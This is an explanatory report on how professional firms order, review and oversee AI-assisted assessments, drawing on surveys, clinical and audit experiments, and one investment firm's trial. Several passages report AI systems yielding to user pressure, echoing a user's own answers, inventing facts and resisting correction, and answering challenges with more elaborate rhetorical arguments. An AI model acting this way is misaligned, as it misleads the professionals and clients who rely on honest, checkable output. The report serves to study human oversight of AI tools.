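# How Professional Firms Integrate and Oversee AI-Assisted Decisions

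## What is an AI-assisted decision in a professional firm?

An AI-assisted decision is a decision that a person or firm makes with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and must answer for. For example, an auditor might plan her tests from an AI summary of a company's board minutes, or a fund manager might sell a holding after reading a risk score that a model helped to produce. A score, opinion, forecast or recommendation that AI helped to produce becomes an AI-assisted assessment once somebody adopts it, however much of it the software wrote. Accountants, lawyers, consultants and investors now work this way routinely, and their firms differ a good deal in how they arrange it.

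### Judgment under a duty

A professional firm sells or acts on expert judgment under a duty to clients, investors or the public. Its customers can rarely check that judgment. A pension fund may wait years to find out whether its asset manager reasoned well, and even then the returns will partly reflect luck. Professional duties partly make up for this. CFA Institute's *AI in Finance* (2026), from the professional body for investment analysts, names duties of loyalty, prudence and care, and argues that analysts need enough grounding in finance to "trust and own model outputs" and to keep a reasonable basis for their decisions. A firm does not always owe its duty to whoever pays it. For example, a company pays its auditor, but investors and lenders rely on the audit opinion.

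The decision also involves sign-off, in which a named person adopts an assessment and becomes answerable for it, as when a partner signs an audit report or a lawyer signs a court filing. Sign-off can be less clear-cut at investment firms, because an investment committee (the group with formal authority to approve or reject investments) often decides as a body on a paper that an analyst wrote. Solon and McBurney report King's College London interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional firms. The interviewees regarded accountability as part of what clients pay for, and doubted that a firm could justify high fees for advice that came mostly from AI. Because the interviewees charge clients for advice, their views are better evidence of how firms see themselves than of what AI can do.

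### The tools, and a habit of their users

Most of these tools rely on language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate new text in reply to a request. A language model can produce a false statement, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case, as fluently as a true one. Practitioners call this hallucination. Firms reduce it with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first retrieves relevant passages from a chosen set of documents and then answers from them. This makes errors less frequent but does not eliminate them.

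An agentic system carries out several steps towards a goal, with some freedom to choose them. On one instruction, it might query a market database, build a spreadsheet from the results and draft a report. *Will 2026 be AI's year?* (2026), from the English chartered accountants' body ICAEW, describes a significant increase in such agents during 2025, as accounting firms developed them and software vendors added them to audit and finance products. The firm must still answer for the work, but an agent can finish all the steps without the pauses in which a colleague would once have looked at the unfinished work.

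Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking, and it can affect even people who know the risk. ICAS (2026), the Scottish chartered accountants' institute, reported that 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could produce errors or reach incorrect decisions, but a person with that general fear can still accept a particular summary with too little checking. Herrmann (2026) notes in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that workers who trust AI too much can cause serious harm, while those who trust it too little lose its efficiency.

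### One assessment in six steps

For example, an asset manager is deciding whether to keep its shares in a manufacturer because it is worried about how the company pays and supervises its executives. The work has six steps: framing the question, gathering evidence, assessing, challenging, deciding and recording. An audit judgment or a legal opinion involves much the same steps.

The portfolio manager first has to frame the question. She might ask whether the pay plan rewards short-term profit at the shareholders' expense, or whether the board is independent enough to say no to the chief executive. These questions call for different evidence. An AI system can propose sub-questions and suggest comparable companies, but in Solon and McBurney's interviews, experts in the field did most of the framing, partly because a language model's answer depends heavily on the exact question and the material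 supplied with it.

The software most obviously saves labour in gathering evidence. CFA Institute gives the example of a retrieval tool that extracts executive pay and governance details for every company in a portfolio and puts them in a table. The tool takes these details from proxy statements, the documents that US companies send to shareholders before a vote. An analyst who used to do this by hand now spends her time checking the data, correcting errors and adding information from other sources. In auditing, *AI in accountancy How to mitigate the risks* (Herman, 2026) describes research for ICAS that followed four people at a medium-sized accounting practice for six months. One of its case studies concerned the use of AI to review board minutes when planning an audit. The resulting advice was to check AI summaries against the original sources and to watch whether the AI is filtering the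 information that reaches the accountant. Filtering is the harder problem, because a reader careful enough to spot a wrong figure still has nothing to alert her to a missing paragraph.

Next the analyst turns the evidence into a judgment, such as rating the manufacturer's governance risk four out of five. An AI system can propose the rating, draft the reasoning or compare the company with its peers. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 survey, reports that 60% of institutional investors used AI to extract metrics from company filings and 50% used it to compare the filings of peer companies. Anyone can check an extracted figure against the filing, but two competent analysts may differ by a point on a rating without either having made a mistake.

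Someone should then challenge the assessment. A colleague might object, for example, that the pay plan looks generous only because of a one-off award. AI can help by looking for inconsistencies between a company's narrative and its accounts, a use reported by 48% of the investors in Cooley's summary, or by drafting the case against the analyst's view. Its contribution to teamwork looks less consistent. The *Consulting Barometer* (2026), a survey by the French business school emlyon, found that AI helped 28% of consulting teams generate options and test hypotheses, but helped only 11% set priorities and pick up weak signals.

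The committee or the portfolio manager now decides whether to keep or sell. An AI system may have supplied a recommendation, and a firm could let the system act on it, but few firms do. In *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), the investment consultancy Mercer reports that 5% of the 131 asset managers it surveyed gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

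Last, the firm records the evidence, the reasoning, the decision, who made it and what part AI played. Software can draft this memo from notes in seconds, but a fluent memo written after the decision may give better reasons than the committee actually had, and someone reading the file later could not tell.

Many of Solon and McBurney's interviewees described their practice as a 20-60-20 rule, in which people do the first 20% of a task and the last 20%, and AI does the middle. People therefore keep the framing and the final judgment. But the percentages describe shares of the task, and influence over the outcome may be divided quite differently. If the AI's work determines which facts the committee sees, it has already shaped much of the decision.

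### Four choices for the firm

A firm that adds AI to this sequence settles, deliberately or by default, where the AI enters, who reviews its output, whether staff may decline to use it, and who is accountable for the result.

The asset manager in the example could use AI only to extract pay data, or could have it propose a risk rating before the analyst has formed her own view. AI can also enter a decision without anyone choosing to use it. Herman recounts a housing claim by the Haringey Law Centre in London that relied on non-existent case law five times. The pupil barrister denied consciously using AI but conceded that she might have relied on the AI summaries in Google's search results without realising it.

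Human review is a person's check of an AI output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer might be the analyst who requested the output, a more senior colleague, or a specialist with no stake in the case. These reviewers will differ in how much time they have and in their reasons to find fault. The residual error is the share of outputs still wrong after review, and clients are exposed to this error rather than the model's raw error rate.

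A policy of optional use lets each professional decide whether to use an approved AI tool on a given case. A firm can instead require the tool or forbid it. Firms approve tools beforehand through certification, which means testing a tool and approving it for a stated use. The UK audit regulator has issued guidance on this process.

Those who might answer for the decision in the example include the analyst, the portfolio manager, the committee and the firm itself. Herman reports that the ICAS researchers advise accountants not to blur the line between their own responsibility and the AI's. That rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't establish which of several people should be responsible, and a committee chair may well have to answer for a rating she never reviewed. A firm can also settle one of the four matters without settling the rest. For example, it can require every analyst to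 use a tool and still leave it unclear who checks the output.

### Integration design and model capability

The four choices are part of a firm's integration design, which is how the firm arranges work around an AI tool: the tool's tasks, the order of steps, the checks and who decides. Model capability is how well the AI system performs a task when the surrounding work is held fixed. The two are easy to confuse because a firm that reports good or bad results "from AI" has always observed their combined effect.

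A hypothetical example shows the difference between them. Suppose two firms with equally good lawyers and models each review a stack of contracts containing 100 risky clauses. The model finds 90 of them, and a lawyer reading unaided finds 80. In the first firm, the lawyer checks only the clauses the model flags, so the firm catches at most 90. In the second, the lawyer reads the whole stack without seeing the flags, and the firm pursues every clause that either the lawyer or the model found. If their misses are unrelated, the model will on average miss a tenth of the 20 clauses the lawyer missed, so the second firm will catch 98. A stronger model that finds 95 clauses would raise the first firm's maximum only to 95.

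The advantage depends on the lawyer catching what the model misses. It shrinks if both have trouble with the same awkward drafting, and disappears if the lawyer finds nothing that the model missed. Reading everything also takes many more hours. The example shows that design can matter more than capability, but only the studies that have compared them can show whether it does in real firms. Herrmann describes the manager's trade-off as a choice between using only AI systems of proven reliability and using less reliable ones for efficiency while imposing strict human oversight.

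### How many professionals use AI

The 2026 figures are high almost everywhere, but the underlying surveys asked different groups different questions, and several sponsors sell AI tools or advice about them.

The most useful figures for lawyers come from the State Bar of Texas, whose *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Legal research was the most common use, and 59% of those who choose not to use AI cited ethical concerns. Legal publishers report higher figures. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of attorneys at law firms reported using AI at least weekly, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% on more than 700 lawyers. Counts of firms can be higher still, since a firm can hold a licence that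 many of its lawyers never use. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details had used legal AI tools in 2025.

Consultants appear to be the heaviest users, but the evidence is thin. In emlyon's survey of only 109 consultants, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, 72% used AI every day, and the school says the panel is not representative. *90% of management consultants use Gen AI in their daily tasks* (2026) reports a figure from LexisNexis, a vendor.

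Estimates of AI use in investment depend on what counts as use. Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), which the US trade body ran with two compliance consultancies, covered compliance staff at 411 adviser firms and found that 80% of the firms had formally adopted AI tools. Mercer asked more narrowly about investment processes and found that 55% of asset managers used AI in at least one, while another 27% were running pilots. Center for Audit Quality's *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), which the US audit profession's body conducted with the polling firm KRC Research, surveyed 100 investors with at least $500 million under management. Of these, 68% made extensive or moderate use of AI in research, but 40% said it had a limited role or none in their decisions.

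The figures for audit are the weakest. *US audit firms shift focus from AI adoption to oversight* (Williams, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC found 66% of US audit and accounting firms had AI in their strategy, in selected functions or in pilot projects. The audit software vendor Caseware paid for that research, and because the figure includes pilots, it is a poor guide to AI use in ordinary engagements. Gartner (2026) polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar and found that 93% of audit leaders reported some AI use, but only 30% reported using it in audit testing. Those respondents work in internal audit, where they check their own employers' controls and do not sign opinions on other companies' accounts. Ipsos' *AI and the Future of the Global Chartered Accountancy Profession* (2025) provides an older baseline for accountants in general, from a survey of 2,718 people for a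 network of chartered bodies that was also not representative. It found that 29% used generative AI in their jobs, according to Business Eye's *Accountants Increasingly Adopting AI Tools*. The fieldwork ended in December 2024 (Chartered Accountants ANZ, 2025), so the present share is probably much higher.

Firms have been slower to adopt arrangements for checking AI than to adopt the tools themselves. In the Investment Adviser Association's survey, 86% of firms had an acceptable-use policy, but only 48% had a formal policy or procedure for human oversight of AI outputs, and 37% had rules for testing and validating those outputs. The gap was wider in emlyon's survey of consultants, where 83% worked in firms with a written AI policy but only 18% said their own team shared and enforced standards for verifying work produced with AI. A plausible reason, offered by Herrmann, is that management's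 rules take effect only so far as they become everyday working conventions, which colleagues form largely among themselves.

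## At which step does the AI come in, and who judges first?

The order in which people and software look at a case is a working convention, and a team can settle it without discussion. The analyst who rates the manufacturer's governance risk can open the AI tool's draft before she reads the company's filings, or she can write down her own rating first. The order may change her rating even when the model and documents are the same, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see.

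Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a random number and then asked them to estimate an unrelated percentage. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) recounts that the median estimate was 45% among people who saw 65 and 25% among people who saw 10, even though they knew the number was random.

An AI rating usually carries some information, unlike a random number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made estimates alone and then with AI advice. On average they moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Whether this did harm depends on how good the advice was, and Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether "anchoring bias" is the right label at all. It is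 more useful for a firm to measure whether its staff follow good advice more often than bad.

### AI-first assessment

In AI-first assessment, the AI system reads the file and produces a draft or score, and a person then reviews it. The tool might rate the manufacturer four out of five and give a page of reasons, and the analyst would accept or change the rating. She sees the score, the reasons and the evidence the tool selected before she has formed her own view. This takes little staff time because one person does one review, though it takes longer if she checks every fact against its source. The firm also has no record of how she would have rated the manufacturer without the tool, so if she keeps the four, nobody can tell later whether she agreed with it or just left it alone.

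*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams made better decisions when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome, and early advice from a poor algorithm made their decisions worse. The case for AI-first work therefore gets stronger as the tool improves. However, a team that has stopped reasoning through cases may struggle to notice if the tool starts to fail.

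### Human first, with AI as challenger

Here the analyst records a rating and her reasons before she opens the tool. The AI system then criticises her assessment or offers its own, and she keeps or revises her rating. The firm has her assessment from before and after the AI's challenge, so it can see what the AI changed. The process saves little labour, because she still makes a complete assessment and then spends time reading and answering the challenge.

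An analyst who judges first can anchor on her own answer. In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Professional pride may add to this. *The Devil's Advocate*, about an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), argues that late AI input makes contradictions more obvious and can make experts, especially senior ones, feel that their standing is threatened.

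The AI's answer can also shift towards the analyst's if she gives the tool her rating along with the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4. One group saw its analysis before answering. The other answered first and pasted their answers into the system with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's input. A physician who shares her diagnoses with the AI may therefore take its answer for an independent second opinion when it partly repeats her own.

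Models newer than GPT-4 have the same weakness. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated patient pressed a mistaken belief on a model over three turns. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when the belief closely resembled the correct diagnosis. In those closer cases, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the belief only 15.7% of the time but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, so pressure can make a model abandon its answer without adopting the user's. A firm can avoid most of this influence with little effort by running the tool on the case file alone, saving the output, and only then showing the tool the analyst's rating for comment.

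### Does it help to answer first?

Experiments disagree on whether the professional or the AI should judge first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who answered first, though this difference could be chance. The AI system alone averaged 87%, higher than the physicians' average in either order.

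*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite ranking, also among physicians. Those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it together with the clinical information, and then those without AI. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, which gave the researchers some insight into the reasons. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

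One possible explanation for the conflict is that the second opinions in Everett and colleagues' trial were contaminated, which would have weakened only the group that answered first. Another is that both groups could read a synthesis comparing their answers with the AI's and then question the system about it. This may have given the AI-first physicians some of the engagement they would otherwise have missed.

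An experiment with auditors, which involved no AI, also suggests caution. Companies' managers often have a preferred figure for an uncertain item in the accounts, and auditing regulators have assumed that auditors who develop an independent estimate are harder to sway. *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence* found that this was true when auditors developed the estimate after hearing management's preference, but those who developed it beforehand remained susceptible because the preference was the most recent thing they had heard. If AI output has a similar effect, an analyst who writes down her rating before seeing the tool's may still be swayed by it. She might do better to go back to the evidence after seeing the tool's rating.

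So having people answer before they see the AI's answer seems a weak protection against error on its own. A stronger reason to do it is to keep a record, because a firm that never collects unaided judgments cannot find out how the tool changes its staff's judgments.

### Parallel assessment

In parallel assessment, a person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's work, and the firm compares their answers once both have finished. This keeps each from anchoring on the other. The firm pays for a full human assessment of every case and needs a way to settle disagreements.

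*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple rule for combining human and AI judgments. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the AI will agree on the right answer in 68% of cases. In another 9.6%, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In 13.6%, the AI is right, the first person is wrong, and the second person sides with the AI. The rule therefore gives the right answer in about 91% of cases, more than a person or the AI would alone, and the firm needs the second person in only 29% of cases.

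Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In every dataset, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In the rearrest and deepfake data, people had answered before they saw the AI's prediction, so those results compare the rule with human-first work.

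Its advantage came from how people treat advice that contradicts them. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person judging independently sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its contrary advice 80% of the time, but the independent tiebreaker sided against it only 47% of the time. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the tiebreaker would have been equally reliable in both situations, so some cases must be hard for people and software alike. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A firm with a less accurate tool or more unusual cases should not count on the same gain.

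Between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person, depending on the task. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) presents this as a saving because the procedure can beat a majority vote of three people with less human work. But a firm that now assigns one analyst to each case would pay more. It could reserve its best people for breaking ties. In Berger and colleagues' data, weak performers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when a strong performer broke the tie, and lost about one point when another weak performer did.

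These were yes-or-no questions, and the tiebreakers had seen neither answer. A professional firm would have to decide whether a three and a four on a five-point scale count as a disagreement. Its tiebreaker would probably be a senior colleague who reads both assessments and knows which one came from the AI, which can reintroduce anchoring.

### AI as a filter

An AI system can also sort cases before any person looks at them. An asset manager might have a tool score every company it could invest in and send the 50 riskiest to its analysts. Nobody reviews the rest, so of the four arrangements this one takes the least staff time when there are many cases. The analysts receive a shortlist, perhaps with scores, and learn nothing about the companies the tool left out.

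Dai and Singh describe the resulting danger in screening for eye disease in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*. If the AI wrongly clears a patient, the patient isn't referred to a specialist who might have caught the mistake. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests, but it brings the patient to someone who can correct it. Analysts face the same asymmetry, and they may also take a company's presence on the shortlist as a sign that something is wrong with it.

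When an AI filters cases before people see them, unusual cases may suffer most. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports signs from a field experiment that AI explanations led people to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas, even though people still looked at every case. A firm that filters can have an analyst judge a random sample of the rejected cases, mixed in with the others so that she does not know which they are.

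AI also filters information within a single file, as in the summaries of board minutes that ICAS studied. An auditor who thinks she is judging first may have started from evidence that the software had already selected.

### The Better Society Capital trial

Better Society Capital, an investment firm, tried parallel assessment on its own portfolio in 2025. It invests in UK funds that seek a social benefit as well as a financial return, and it scores its investments on their social impact every year. For the trial, it had an AI tool score the same investments. Andreou, Essl and Rogers (2025) describe what happened in *We Tested AI Impact Assessments. Here's What We Learned*, an article for Stanford Social Innovation Review.

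The trial covered 45 startups. The "deal lead", the employee responsible for each investment, scored it from one to four on three questions: who benefits, how deeply, and what the investment contributes. This produced 135 scores. The firm then gave Perplexity Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report with references, more than 200 lines of instructions and had it score the same startups from public information. The head of impact for the venture team picked out 72 scores where the deal lead and the AI differed, excluding those where the AI had made an obvious error, and reconsidered them with the deal leads using all the information they had. The AI's original scores matched the final set in 81% of cases, and the deal leads' original scores matched it in 64%.

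The article does not report how the 72 reconsidered scores were resolved, but the percentages allow an estimate, assuming the other 63 were all exact agreements that nobody changed.

| Outcome | Scores | Deal lead matched final score | AI matched final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores agreed | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Final score sided with the AI | about 46 | 0 | about 46 |
| Final score sided with the deal lead | about 23 | about 23 | 0 |
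| Final score matched neither | about 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | about 86 (64%) | about 109 (81%) |

The assumption matters because the article is unclear about how the firm counted obvious AI errors. Some of the 63 may be cases where the AI was plainly wrong and the deal lead's score stood. If the percentages cover all 135 scores, only about three of the 63 can be such cases. If the firm dropped these cases before calculating the percentages, the estimate doesn't hold and the 81% makes the AI look better than it was.

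### Why 81% against 64% is not a measure of accuracy

For the reconsidered scores, the people who chose the final score sided with the AI about twice as often as with the deal lead. But they had already seen both answers, so the final scores show only which answer they found more convincing after a discussion that the AI had helped to shape.

The same problem arises with medical tests. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* against judging a new test by a procedure that uses the test's own result, because the comparison will probably favour the new test. The deal leads' scores also fed into the final set, so both percentages may be too high, and nobody can say by how much for each.

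The two sides also gave unequal explanations. A deal lead's score came with one to three sentences, which Andreou and colleagues admit often meant little to anyone who did not know the investment, while the AI supplied a long rationale with references. Lane and colleagues found that, under a heavy screening load, such rationales made people rely more on AI recommendations without strengthening their own judgment. On the other hand, the deal leads took part in the reconsideration and had some reason to defend their original scores. They still gave way often, which suggests that the AI had found things they had missed. This is plausible because the tool commonly consulted more than 50 sources per investment.

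The 63 remaining scores have a different weakness, since nobody appears to have investigated them further. Two scorers can agree and both be wrong, and on a four-point scale they will sometimes agree by chance. The FDA calls re-examining only the disagreements "discrepant resolution" and knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from it. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also reports that researchers typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. Andreou and colleagues make no strong claim here either, and say they would want more rigorous testing before comparing the AI with their staff.

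### Invented facts and a £10 subscription

The AI can give a correct score while relying on a false fact. Andreou and colleagues did not track invented facts, but estimate that 10–20% of the AI's assessments contained some, despite several lines of instructions forbidding them. If each assessment covers one startup, that is about five to nine of the 45. On the reading above, at most about three scores can have been obvious errors, so most of the inventions either left the score unchanged or were not obvious. It often took two or three further prompts before the tool acknowledged a mistake, so a reviewer with only a mild suspicion might well have given up.

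Some disagreements involved no factual mistake. One startup sold personalised nutrition for about £10 a month, which the firm had traditionally regarded as too expensive for people on the lowest incomes. The AI classed it as affordable because comparable services, including a chain of social enterprise gyms, charged more and still counted as affordable. The firm had never specified whether "affordable" meant within a poor household's budget or cheap compared with the alternatives, and the AI switched between the two meanings. The judges had to choose a definition to settle such cases, so it makes little sense to record the result as a win for either scorer.

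This confused the firm at first but then proved useful, because it led the firm to look more closely at what it meant by affordability. Parallel assessment probably helped. The clash became visible because a deal lead had independently applied the firm's unwritten rule. A deal lead who started from a well-referenced draft that described the product as affordable might have agreed with it.

That is a reason to be careful with the firm's next idea, AI-first work, in which a central team would run the AI analysis and pass it to the deal leads and the head of impact for review. This could save time. Staff had spent between 15 minutes and a couple of hours on each assessment, and the firm estimates that the AI process takes no more than 15 to 20 minutes once optimised, not counting the dozens of rounds of work that went into the instructions. But the trial tested deal leads as independent scorers,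 so it doesn't show how well they would catch errors in a finished draft. Andreou, who is now Better Society Capital's Head of AI, and his co-authors say staff may trust a compelling AI over their own judgment.

### What an independent test would need

The firm would first need reference scores from people who had seen neither original answer. A small panel of outside specialists could score the startups from a common file, using definitions fixed in advance, including one for affordability. If the firm also wanted them to grade written assessments, it could hide which came from the AI. Everett and colleagues did this in their trial, and their graders agreed closely with each other. Specialists can still be wrong about social impact, but not because they had read the AI's draft.

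The panel should score all 135 items, or at least a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements, as the FDA recommends. The deal leads and the AI should work from the same information, or the firm should report results separately for startups where private knowledge matters. Someone should also check the facts in each assessment and count the invented ones, whatever its score.

To choose between arrangements, the firm would have to test them directly. It could assign startups at random to AI-first, human-first and parallel work, then compare the final scores with the panel's and record the hours spent. It should also keep the scores that people and the AI produce alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a way to do this with less work, in which a firm replays only some tasks with a person alone and some with the AI alone, and replays more tasks for whichever comparison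 is harder to settle. In the clinical data used there, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but no better than the AI alone. A hospital that compared clinicians with AI only to clinicians without it could therefore have kept the wrong arrangement.

The main obstacle would be sample size. Three scores for the same startup are not independent, so the sample has to be counted in startups. Splitting 45 startups between three arrangements leaves 15 in each, which is enough to detect only a very large difference. A firm like Better Society Capital would probably have to combine several years of assessments or run the test jointly with other investors.

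## When does human review improve an AI's assessment?

If Better Society Capital moves to AI-first work, its deal leads will check finished drafts instead of scoring startups themselves. Their checking will improve the AI's scores only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

### A formula for residual error

Suppose an AI system rates the governance risk of 1,000 companies and gets 50 wrong, so its error rate, p, is 5%. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ratings (d = 0.6) and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02). She fixes 30 of the 50 wrong ratings and leaves 20, but she also spoils 19 of the 950 that were right. The firm ends up with 39 wrong ratings, a residual error of 3.9%. In general:

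residual error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

If an AI makes errors in a share p of its outputs, a reviewer who fixes a share d of those errors misses the error in p(1 − d) of all outputs. If she also introduces errors into a share f of the correct outputs, she adds errors to (1 − p)f of all outputs. Her review lowers the error rate only when the share of outputs she fixes, pd, is larger than (1 − p)f.

If the same reviewer checks a better model that gets only 10 ratings wrong, she leaves four of them uncorrected and wrongly changes about 20 of the 990 right ones, so her review raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%. With these values of d and f, review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.2%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses almost the same formula but leaves out f, so under its formula review can never do harm.

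The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that somebody could establish which. Replacing one wrong rating with another does not count as a correction. The example also assumes that d and f stay the same when the model improves, which is doubtful. The value of p also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from consultations. The share of notes flagged for errors rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A firm therefore has to measure p, d and f by the same standard.

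Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose the AI misses signs of fraud, while the reviewer makes needless downgrades that a colleague soon reverses. At a 1% error rate, she removes six errors per 1,000 ratings and adds about 20. Her review is still worthwhile if an error she removes would have done more than about 3.3 times as much harm as one she adds.

Checking also takes the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the minutes spent. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with once it has left the firm, checking is worth the time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

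### When reviewers reject good advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their cited sources and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

However, the paper's counts also show that the AI was right in 87.5% of these decisions. The physicians corrected about 34% of its errors and answered wrongly in about 10% of the cases where it was right. The AI improved the physicians' answers, but their review raised the error rate from the AI's 12.5% to 17.4%. With those values of d and f, review would have helped only if the AI had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

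In 61 of the 67 cases where the AI was right and the physician's final answer was wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's. A reviewer who has no earlier answer to defend may well reject correct AI answers less often.

Auditors also reject good advice, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its quality. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes research in which auditors felt that AI threatened the adequacy of their skills and defensively discounted high-quality AI-based advice. More generally, *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from earlier research that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. People may therefore keep overriding too large a share of a tool's good outputs even as it improves.

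A poor draft is much easier for a reviewer to improve than a good one. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. When a draft has that many errors, even a moderately careful reviewer will correct far more than she introduces.

### How many errors do professionals catch?

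To measure d, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they often plant them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional access to diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

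An earlier mammography experiment, described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, found larger effects. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced, so even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time.

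Other experiments report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. In the pathology experiment described earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But those 560 include cases where the AI's advice was good, so the figure understates how often bad advice misled experts. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. For an identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates of 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 9.0% among the general public.

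Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task, while all four of the others tested experts on tasks that matched their work. This is a good reason to discount results from crowd workers, but less reason to discount the medical trials, whose participants were qualified and did tasks that resembled their ordinary work. Even in those trials, however, carelessness could not harm a real patient.

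AI drafts are difficult to review partly because they read well. A partner reviewing a junior's memo can use hesitant wording and gaps in the logic as cues to look deeper. Accountants Daily's *When the draft becomes the truth* argues that AI drafts lack these cues. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it fits the trial results.

Questioning the model does not necessarily help either. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI-generated analysis, the model responded with more elaborate arguments for it instead of reconsidering. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Her claim goes further than the evidence, because a reviewer can check the original document without asking the model.

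### Why detection may fall as errors become rare

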